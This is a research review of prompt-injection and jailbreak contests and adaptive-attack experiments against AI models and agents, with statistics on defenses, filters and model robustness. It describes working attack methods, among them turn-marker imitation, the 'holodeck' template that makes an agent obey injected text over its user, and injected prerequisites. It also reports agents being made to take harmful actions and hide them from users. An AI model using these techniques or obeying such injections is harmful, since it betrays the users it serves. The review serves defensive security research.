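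To find out how much the defenses overlapped, the team replayed the last attack from each session against all three middle levels, leaving out attacks that the short prompt had already stopped. Blocking a message if any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of the attacks but refused 38% of the borderline requests. Blocking it only if all three flagged it refused just 1% of those requests but stopped only 15% of the attacks. The defenses were worth combining because they caught different attacks, but they also wrongly refused different requests, and the stricter rule refused all of those.

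Pfister and colleagues also tested a defense that responds to a player's earlier attempts by ending the session after a set number of blocked messages. Most players set off a defense several times before they found a prompt that worked. With the combined defense and a limit of three, this rule stopped 75% of the successful attacks that none of the middle levels had caught. To estimate the cost to users, the team assumed that the defense wrongly flags each harmless message independently with probability *p*. A user who sends *L* messages then keeps the session, under a limit of *T*, with probability

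Σ C(*L*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*L* − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to *T* − 1.

With the combined defense's error rates for GPT-4 and a limit of three, someone who sends ten typical messages has less than a 0.1% chance of losing the session, so most people would never notice the limit. The chance rises to about 51% for ten borderline messages, which would make the assistant nearly unusable for a security consultant.

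The 75% comes from recorded sessions in which players did not know about any limit. An attacker who knew about the limit could make two attempts and then open a new session, so the rule works best where new accounts are expensive or the defender can link accounts to the same attacker.

### The email assistant in LLMail-Inject

Gandalf's players could read every reply, but someone who hides an injection in an email usually can't see what the recipient's assistant does with it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results of a contest that Microsoft designed around this situation for SaTML 2025. Contestants emailed a simulated user whose assistant could read the inbox and send messages. They tried to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address without the user having asked it to.

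The contest had four retrieval levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. In the third, the user asked about a project, and the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. The fourth worked the same way, but the assistant also had to copy a profit forecast from another email into its message. Microsoft combined each level with two models (its own small open model Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) and five defenses, making 40 combinations. Contestants knew which defense they faced.

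The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 621 participants. They formed 292 teams according to Abdelnabi and colleagues, or 224 according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*. An attack had to meet five conditions in a row, and the 370,724 submissions dropped out as follows:

- The search retrieved about 362,000 of the emails.
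- The defenses failed to flag about 180,000 of those.
- About 7,200 of the unflagged emails made the assistant call its tool for sending mail.
- About 6,100 of these calls had the right address.
- In 3,018 cases (0.8% of all submissions) the content was also right.

Of the emails the defenses flagged, 19% made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of unflagged emails. Attackers faced a trade-off because the text that worked best on the assistant was also easier to detect. About 21,400 flagged emails met every other condition for success, so the filters stopped roughly seven of every eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

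### Each defense alone and all together

One of the five defenses, spotlighting, modified the prompt. It put random delimiters around the emails, replaced the spaces between words with a random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The other individual defenses were filters. Prompt Shield is a trained classifier that reads the text, and the LLM judge is a language model prompted to look for injections. TaskTracker compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to detect drift from the user's task. The fifth defense combined the other four.

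Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the defenses by the share of attempting teams that succeeded. The middle column below covers the fourth retrieval level with GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages over all levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – |
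| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | – |

Results varied widely between teams. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948 submissions, almost twice the mean. Teams also learned as they went. They needed an average of 157 submissions to beat Prompt Shield on the first retrieval level but only 55 on the fourth, which was supposed to be harder. The judge remained difficult, with averages of 677 and 535. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that it did well because its prompt described the specific situation, in which an attacker might try to make an email assistant send mail. It was also the most expensive defense to run.

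Spotlighting almost completely stopped attacks on Phi-3 when the assistant had many emails to read, probably because Phi-3 could no longer process text in such an odd format. The researchers therefore excluded this setting from their analysis. For the filters, they chose thresholds that kept false alarms below 5% on test emails, which could still mean several in every hundred messages. Some public classifiers raised so many more false alarms that the team left them out. Ordinary email is hard for these filters because it is full of requests, most of them addressed to the human reader.

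### How the winners worked without seeing the output

After each submission, contestants learned only which of the five conditions their email had met, but this was enough to let them solve the problem one condition at a time. The overall winner, who competed alone and beat 36 of the 40 combinations, told Microsoft that building up a prompt in small steps worked better than starting with a complex one. A winning team from the later phase said it always made its first breakthrough by finding text that reliably made the assistant call the tool, and worked out how to get past the filters afterwards.

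Most of the leading teams imitated the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, so that the model would treat part of the email as a new request from the user. Ye and colleagues later measured this confusion about roles inside models. The teams then adapted the email to the defense, making it resemble ordinary correspondence to get past the judge and presenting the unwanted action as part of the summary to get past TaskTracker. One team from the security company Trend Micro defeated the full combination of defenses by adding these adaptations one after another, starting with the one for the judge.

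Two of the prizewinning teams reported that an email that got past the judge would usually also get past Prompt Shield and TaskTracker without changes, but Spotlighting required a different approach.

### A second phase with revised defenses

Microsoft used the attacks from the main phase to improve the defenses, then invited contestants back for five weeks in March and April 2025. It had a language model rewrite the judge's prompt using the emails that had fooled the judge. It also updated the other filters, removed special markers from incoming mail, and replaced the spotlighting levels with plainer delimiters and instructions on every level.

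It also added a blocklist of earlier successful attacks. For each one, a model wrote paraphrases, and the software measured how far these were from the original in a numerical representation of meaning. It then blocked any new email that was as close to the original as the farthest paraphrase, or closer. This gives a statistical guarantee for rewordings by the same model, but not for attacks reworded in other ways.

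Contestants made 90,916 submissions in this phase, and 306 of them (0.3%) succeeded. On a leaderboard for the first retrieval level, 23 teams had beaten Prompt Shield on Phi-3, and three had beaten the full combination of defenses. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

The revisions probably account for much of the improvement, but the second phase also differed from the main phase in other ways. It was shorter and used only the first two retrieval levels, and one of its winning teams had just six days. The result also comes from a defender who had seen hundreds of thousands of submissions, which few developers ever will.

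### Anthropic's bounty on its filters

Anthropic tested its filters in a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one that checks the user's input and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. The team trained both on examples a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the attacks in this program were jailbreaks.

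Attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. They received ten such questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many the model answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. One report at first seemed completely successful, but it was helped by a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

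These filters were too strict for a real product, because they refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. It did well on automated tests, but the attackers in the bounty did not test it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on further bounties against four later versions. In the paper, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

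| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

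The newest version clearly places less of a burden on Anthropic and ordinary users, but it is less certain to be more secure. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If the newest version were no more secure, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the first of these versions, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the second, after 100 hours. They found none against the other two, although experts outside the bounty found some against the third, with much effort and automated tools. The first bounty's finding of no universal jailbreaks therefore did not carry over to filters that refused fewer harmless requests and faced more attacks.

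### What stacking costs an attacker

In these contests, stacking defenses made attacks harder, but by less than one might expect from the number of layers. On the fourth level of LLMail-Inject, 32% of teams beat the judge and 17% beat all four defenses together, so adding the other three only about halved the success rate. If the four had failed independently, about 4% of teams would have beaten the combination, which is the product of the separate success rates. The actual rate was roughly four times that, presumably because the same skilled teams beat each defense and because their emails transferred between filters. In Gandalf, successful players on GPT-4 needed 87 attacks against the combination, about 2.6 times the 34 they needed against the long prompt. That ratio may understate the benefit, since the players who reached the last level were better and had more practice.

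A stack of defenses looks much stronger against replayed attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the filters on 25,323 distinct emails that had made the assistant call its tool, and the combined filters flagged 99.8% of them. Most of those emails came from contestants who had only one defense to beat. During the contest, teams could keep revising their attacks, and one in six teams got through.

The extra effort required also varies widely among attackers, because their skills differ so much. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studied a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Of these, 98% solved the easiest, typically within 20 minutes of starting, but only 34% solved the last, which required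 several steps to reach private performance reviews. Among the 124 people who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the last one. Of the other 93 solvers, 46 tried it and one succeeded.

If attackers on deployed systems vary in skill as much as the contestants did, layered defenses will stop most of them completely and only delay the best. The delay helps a defender who notices the attempts and revises the defenses, as Microsoft did between the phases of LLMail-Inject. If the defenses don't change, the first success takes the most effort. Tran Huu Bach, who won a prize in the main phase, had a language model reword an email once its structure worked, and about one in 10 to 15 versions got through.

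## Recurring public contests against frontier models

Most contests with organizer-written defenses tested only a handful of models, often cheap ones. Since September 2024, Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run contests that each test many frontier models (the most capable at the time), and it has added newer models over time. The main defenses are the model's training and the rules in its system prompt. These contests could show whether models are becoming harder to break, but only if the scenarios, number of attempts and definition of success stay the same across models.

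### Twenty-two models in spring 2025

Gray Swan ran a contest in attacking AI agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and awarded $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, whose names the organizers hid, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. The agents had rules for their jobs, such as keeping one patient's medical records from another. Contestants tried to make them leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions.

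About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model in every scenario. Zou and colleagues also give rates per user session, which are higher, presumably because a session could contain several attempts. By that measure, 27.1% of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 5.7% of direct attacks. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, at 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks. Contestants chose how to attack, so part of the difference may come from which scenarios and models they used each method on.

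The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, when contestants had already had weeks to develop attacks on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's rate.

The team turned the results into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). For each pairing of a model and a scenario, they kept up to five successful attacks that also passed a stricter automatic check. Across 22 models and 44 scenarios, the benchmark included 4,700 of a possible 4,840 attacks, so contestants had found several successful attacks for nearly every pairing.

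Zou and colleagues replayed these attacks against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, also did poorly. Every attack in the set had already worked on some model, so these rates apply only to an attacker who already has a good collection.

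### Harm and concealment

In late 2025 Gray Swan held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena), which allowed only indirect injections. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues counted about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. They left a pilot with four scenarios out of their results, so the success rates by model cover at most 37 scenarios.

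In each scenario, an agent is partway through an ordinary task when it reads outside material that the attacker has partly written. The agent uses tools for tasks such as shopping, health care or running a home in 18 scenarios, works on code in 15, and operates a computer through screenshots in eight. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

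Most contests count an attack as successful once the agent takes the harmful action, regardless of what it tells the user. In the IPI Arena, the agent's final reply usually also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply on concealment and sometimes on other criteria, such as whether the agent gave a false explanation. The organizers used both checks in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the language model in two.

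The extra check on the reply lowers the attack success rate (ASR) considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check, for an ASR of 8.5% per attempt. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so its ASR of 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company that wants to know how often an agent would delete files, whether or not the user noticed, needs the higher figures.

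In other respects, the contest made attacks easier than usual. Contestants saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, down to the arguments of the tool call. A real attacker would have to guess much of this or find it out beforehand. Gray Swan also asked model providers to turn off any filters they normally ran. But contestants had only one message to deceive the agent and could not build on its reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, but this bound applies only to attackers with the skill and patience of these contestants.

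### Differences between models

The other Claude models came closest to Opus 4.5, with attacks succeeding on 1.0% of attempts against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Uneven attention from attackers probably doesn't explain the differences between models. Each participant saw the models under random names and started with an effectively random one. Most models had 130 to 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates.

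More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but with 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Zou and colleagues had also found that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break. Both teams found that a model's family predicted its resistance to attack better than its capability did, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter most.

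Training a model specifically to resist prompt injections was not enough to make it more resistant than other models. Meta's SecAlign 70B had such training, but the benchmark that Gray Swan later built from the contest included 217 successful attacks against it, compared with 163 against GPT-5. The benchmark included at most nine successful attacks against each model in each scenario, and SecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it could not process images.

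Close rankings are uncertain because the organizers turned off "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before acting, for every model except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. When they later replayed attacks against Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with thinking on and 35% with it off.

The attack success rate also varied by task. It was 4.8% per attempt for agents with specialized tools, 3.1% for agents operating a computer and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real transcripts, which resemble safety training data. Not every model followed this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

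### A steady stream of successes

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the number of successful attacks on every model grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau.

A straight line means that the chance of success per attempt stayed about the same, but contestants may not have kept finding new weaknesses. The organizers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched an earlier attack on the same model and scenario, so a contestant who had found a working injection could change a few words and add another success to the total.

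For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, an attack success rate of 8.5% over 19,600 attempts is about 1,670 successes. Contestants broke all 37 available scenarios, so at least 97% of those successes were against scenarios that somebody had already broken. A curve that counted broken scenarios would have flattened at 37, however many attempts followed.

Several curves were not quite straight. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and the open model Qwen3 VL 235B became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because contestants had found a strategy they could reuse. Sharp rises for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios. The curves show progress against models that did not change, so on their own they are little evidence of how attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

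### Concentrated weaknesses

Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324. If every attempt had also had the same 0.5% chance of success, the chance of breaking a given scenario would have been

1 − (1 − 0.005)^324 ≈ 80%,

and about 30 scenarios would have broken. In fact, contestants broke 13, or 35%.

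Either the model was much weaker in some scenarios than in others, or contestants neglected many of them. Contestants could choose their scenarios, so neglect must explain some of the gap. But it could explain all of the gap only if their effort was extremely lopsided. For example, if every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, contestants would have broken about 13 scenarios by making 85% of their attempts in five scenarios and spreading the rest over the other 32. Differences in the model's resistance more likely explain most of the gap, especially since all the successful attacks in Anthropic's computer-use tests of the later Claude Opus 5 were in a single scenario.

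Each scenario received only about 324 attempts on average, so one that nobody broke may still be vulnerable. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about one in five scenarios would still be unbroken after 324 attempts.

### What happens when attacks move between models

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by replaying the 2,679 successful attacks in their benchmark against all 13 models and two others. On Qwen3 VL 235B, 53% of the attacks worked, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then grouped the attacks by the model each had originally succeeded against.

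| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | Over 10% on every model except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models | 0% |

An attack that beat the strongest model usually had a good chance of beating any other, while attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring contest, which used earlier models. There, attacks that had beaten o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to attacks that had beaten other models.

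Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on strong models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak ones use simpler tricks that better training stops. A simpler possible explanation is that most models resist the same kinds of attack to different degrees. An attack that gets past the most resistant model would then also get past the rest. Both explanations could be true, and the matrix is not enough to distinguish them.

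Contestants' methods may have exaggerated the asymmetry. They could develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it until it beat Claude Opus 4.5. Such an attack would count as having beaten Opus 4.5, and it would be expected to work on the easy model too, since it was developed there. The sample is also small enough, at 44 attacks, that chance alone can move a measured rate of 44% by about 15 percentage points in either direction, and by more if several attacks came from the same template.

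An attack also does not work every time on the model it originally beat. When the team reran attacks on their original Claude and GPT targets, at least half worked again. The 44–81% success rate for attacks from Opus 4.5 is therefore high, since even repeating an attack on the same model can fail almost half the time.

The asymmetry makes the choice of test attacks important for defenders. Gray Swan published 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, choosing ones that had failed on every closed model so that publication would do little harm. If a company replays them against its Claude or GPT assistant and none succeed, it has learned almost nothing about how well the assistant would resist a determined attacker.

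### One template in 21 scenarios

Some attacks transferred between tasks as well as models. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues converted the text of each successful attack into 768 numbers representing its meaning, and linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. Five of the linked groups each covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, all small variations on one template, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The injected text described the agent's surroundings as a simulation, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and itself as the simulation's control panel. The agent then gave the panel's instructions more authority than the user's request. None of the other four groups covered more than eight scenarios. Three of them also relied on invented rules or official-looking formats, while the fourth placed harmless material, such as a job application,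 before its instructions.

Calling the holodeck template universal overstates the result a little, because 63 attacks can have broken at most a third of the 189 pairings of nine models with 21 scenarios. The figures show that an attacker could adapt the template to quite different tasks by changing a few words, but not how often it worked, because they leave out its failures.

The spring contest had produced a similar template. With only the harmful request changed, a single message got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. One weakness in how a model assigns authority can expose both an agent's purchases and its edits to programs, which its designer may think of as separate problems.

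### Comparing model generations

Differences between the two contests could alone account for much of the apparent improvement in model robustness. In spring 2025, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions. At the end of the year, the worst model had an attack success rate of 8.5%, measured per attempt rather than per session. The contests also used different models and scenarios, and the IPI Arena usually required concealment.

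Replaying the same attacks on an old and a new model gives a fairer comparison. Of the IPI Arena attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This slightly favors the newer model, since 344 of the 2,679 attacks were chosen because they had beaten the older one. But even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates on the remaining attacks would be 37% and about 18%.

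Gemini 3 Pro was still far from secure. The Decoder reported that in a Gray Swan test, stronger attacks succeeded up to 92% of the time against rivals of Claude Opus 4.5, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

A newer benchmark allows comparisons between more recent models. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI, and it contains 1,130 attacks that work broadly across 28 scenarios. It replaced the ART benchmark in Anthropic's tests because the Claude models were resisting nearly all of the older attacks. Those attacks had broken almost every agent in 2025, about a year earlier.

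Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 results. Each rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
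| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Progress was uneven. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate was almost two thirds lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It also did better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reported in June as having the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and the other two versions of GPT-5.6 did considerably worse. A newer model is not necessarily harder to break, and a customer who switches to another version within the same generation may double the risk of a successful attack.

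These figures come from replayed attacks, so they don't measure how the models would fare against an adaptive attacker. They also can't be compared directly with the contest's rates, which include contestants' failed drafts, whereas the benchmark uses attacks selected because they work widely. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0.5% per attempt in the IPI Arena and Opus 4.8 has the same rate on the newer benchmark, but this doesn't mean the two models are equally resistant.

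The companies in the table also have a stake in it. Anthropic proposed the IPI Arena, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write its analysis. After the contest, companies received the successful attacks on their own models and on open models, to use in training. Gray Swan withheld the remaining attacks to keep the benchmark useful. This data may have helped Anthropic, but it cannot easily explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which took part on similar terms.

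Government involvement provides a partial check, because UK AISI and CAISI received all the attacks and can run the benchmark themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the center contributed to the analysis methods and will use the data to improve its own tests.

### Later rounds and IPI Black

Gray Swan planned to repeat the IPI Arena every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because fixed benchmarks go out of date quickly. It has run the contest more often than that, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New scenarios keep companies from preparing for a known test, but they make it hard to compare one round with the next. A lower ASR in August than in April could mean that the models improved or that the scenarios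 were harder to attack. Replaying some old scenarios in each round would help distinguish the two.

The largest contest so far, IPI Black, began on October 20, 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and that Gray Swan would release new scenarios weekly through November 2. No results had appeared by early December.

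Unlike the earlier rounds, IPI Black has contestants attack what Reflection AI describes as production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to its tools. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the models on its public platform have their safeguards in place. The results should therefore be closer to what an attacker would face in a real product than those of the first IPI Arena, where the filters were off. They will also be harder to interpret, because when an attack fails, the model, its prompt, a filter or the harness could have stopped it.

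Reflection AI's harness, Mirror, includes a prompt-level defense, a short policy that tells the agent to treat tool output as data, take its goals only from the user and ignore any instructions it finds elsewhere. Before release, Reflection AI tested the policy on 11 models by replaying one injection in which the attacker posed as the user. The rates below are per attacked task, with 949 tasks for each model and setting.

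| Model | ASR without the policy | ASR with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

The policy reduced Beam's completion rate on ordinary tasks only slightly, from 87.6% to 86.6%. Adding a few sentences made a large difference, even on weak models, but the attacker knew nothing about them. Reflection AI notes that the results don't measure how well the policy works against attackers who adapt. If Beam entered IPI Black in the same harness, the policy faces a much harder test there, because contestants have had three weeks to find wording that defeats it.

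### A smaller pool of capable attackers

Fredrikson told Kahn that breaking models has become much harder since the first contest in September 2024. At that time, some open models from Chinese companies failed within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could take many hours, but skilled contestants usually broke them within about a day. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical knowledge, and according to Fredrikson, fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

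The public figures are not enough to confirm or refute this. About 15,000 people belonged to the platform's online community at its height, and the number has not fallen, though Kahn reports that Gray Swan had to work hard to keep them engaged. Membership is also a poor measure of skill or activity. The number of contestants fell from nearly 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 in the first IPI Arena, but that contest was shorter and offered less than a quarter of the prize money. Some of the best attackers may also have moved to paid work, since Gray Swan invites top performers to test real systems and runs private contests under confidentiality agreements.

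Fredrikson's account of the models fits the benchmark results for Claude and Gemini better than those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the spring 2025 contest, Zou likewise praised the progress of some recent models but said much work remained. Gray Swan sells security testing to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in how the public sees both the danger and the progress.

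If capable attackers are leaving, the contests will become harder to interpret. A model could have a lower attack success rate than its predecessor because it resists attacks better, or because fewer skilled people tried to break it. Replayed attacks don't depend on who takes part, but they miss whatever a skilled person would have invented for the new model. Automated attackers may eventually make up for some of the lost skill.

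Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates. But a contest depends heavily on its most active members. In the first IPI Arena, the top 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Four of the five widely transferable templates, including the holodeck, each came from a single contestant, so losing even a few people could change a contest's results.

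## Experiments with attackers that adapt to the defense

Researchers can avoid some weaknesses of both contests and replayed attacks by using a program that attacks one defense, reads the result and revises the attack. In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second*.

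### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues chose 12 published defenses from four families:

- **Prompts.** Spotlighting relies on delimiters, and prompt sandwiching on a repeated user request. RPO adds a passage that an optimization program has tuned to block known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta's SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
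- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor try to recognize malicious text.
- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and suspects an injection if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs.

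All four attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and revised them. The first used the target model's internal numbers to calculate which token changes would help most. This method requires full access to the model and is still unreliable, so the team used it only against RPO. The second was a language model that the team trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. It had five rounds to improve each attack. The third was a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attacks, eight at a time, while another model graded the results from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per case. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

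The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing what the rule is meant to measure. Against StruQ, for example, the trained attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but revealed little about the defense.

### Attack success rates against static and adaptive attackers

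Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email, workplace chat and travel bookings. They used 80 cases, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack succeeded, first with the benchmark's standard attack and then with the search program. It omits SecAlign, which is itself a model.

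| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search program | GPT-5 Mini, search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on this benchmark, but the search program reached 96%. The trained attacker defeated the other two training defenses, succeeding in every case against Circuit Breakers and in every case the team tried against StruQ. It reached an ASR of 98% against RPO. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the trained attacker got past it every time and made the target do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

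The filters failed largely because the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes. A filter strict enough to flag them would also flag much legitimate text, and some of these filters were already too strict to be practical. The agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter, but 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

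They left out defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks in their test cases could not succeed against such a design. The experiment therefore shows that adaptive attackers can beat a wide range of prompts, training methods and filters, but it provides little evidence about system-level defenses.

### Why emphasizing the user's request failed

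The standard attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-level defenses against injection, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The 1% rate was for Spotlighting used with SecAlign, a model that Meta had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the standard attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Much of the prompt's apparent strength therefore came from the model it was used with.

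Both defenses make the user's request more prominent, on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from it. The successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could fulfill that request. Suppose a user asks who is coming to an event, and an attacker has written in the calendar entry that the guest list stays locked until someone emails the organizer. An agent that gives more weight to the user's request then has more reason to send the email.

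Repeating the request after the calendar entry doesn't help, because the request and the injection no longer conflict. Delimiters have a related weakness, because the agent has to use facts from the marked text to answer the user, and the injection looks like another fact about how the calendar works.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defense and 14 with either defensive prompt. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-level defenses did not improve on the undefended model.

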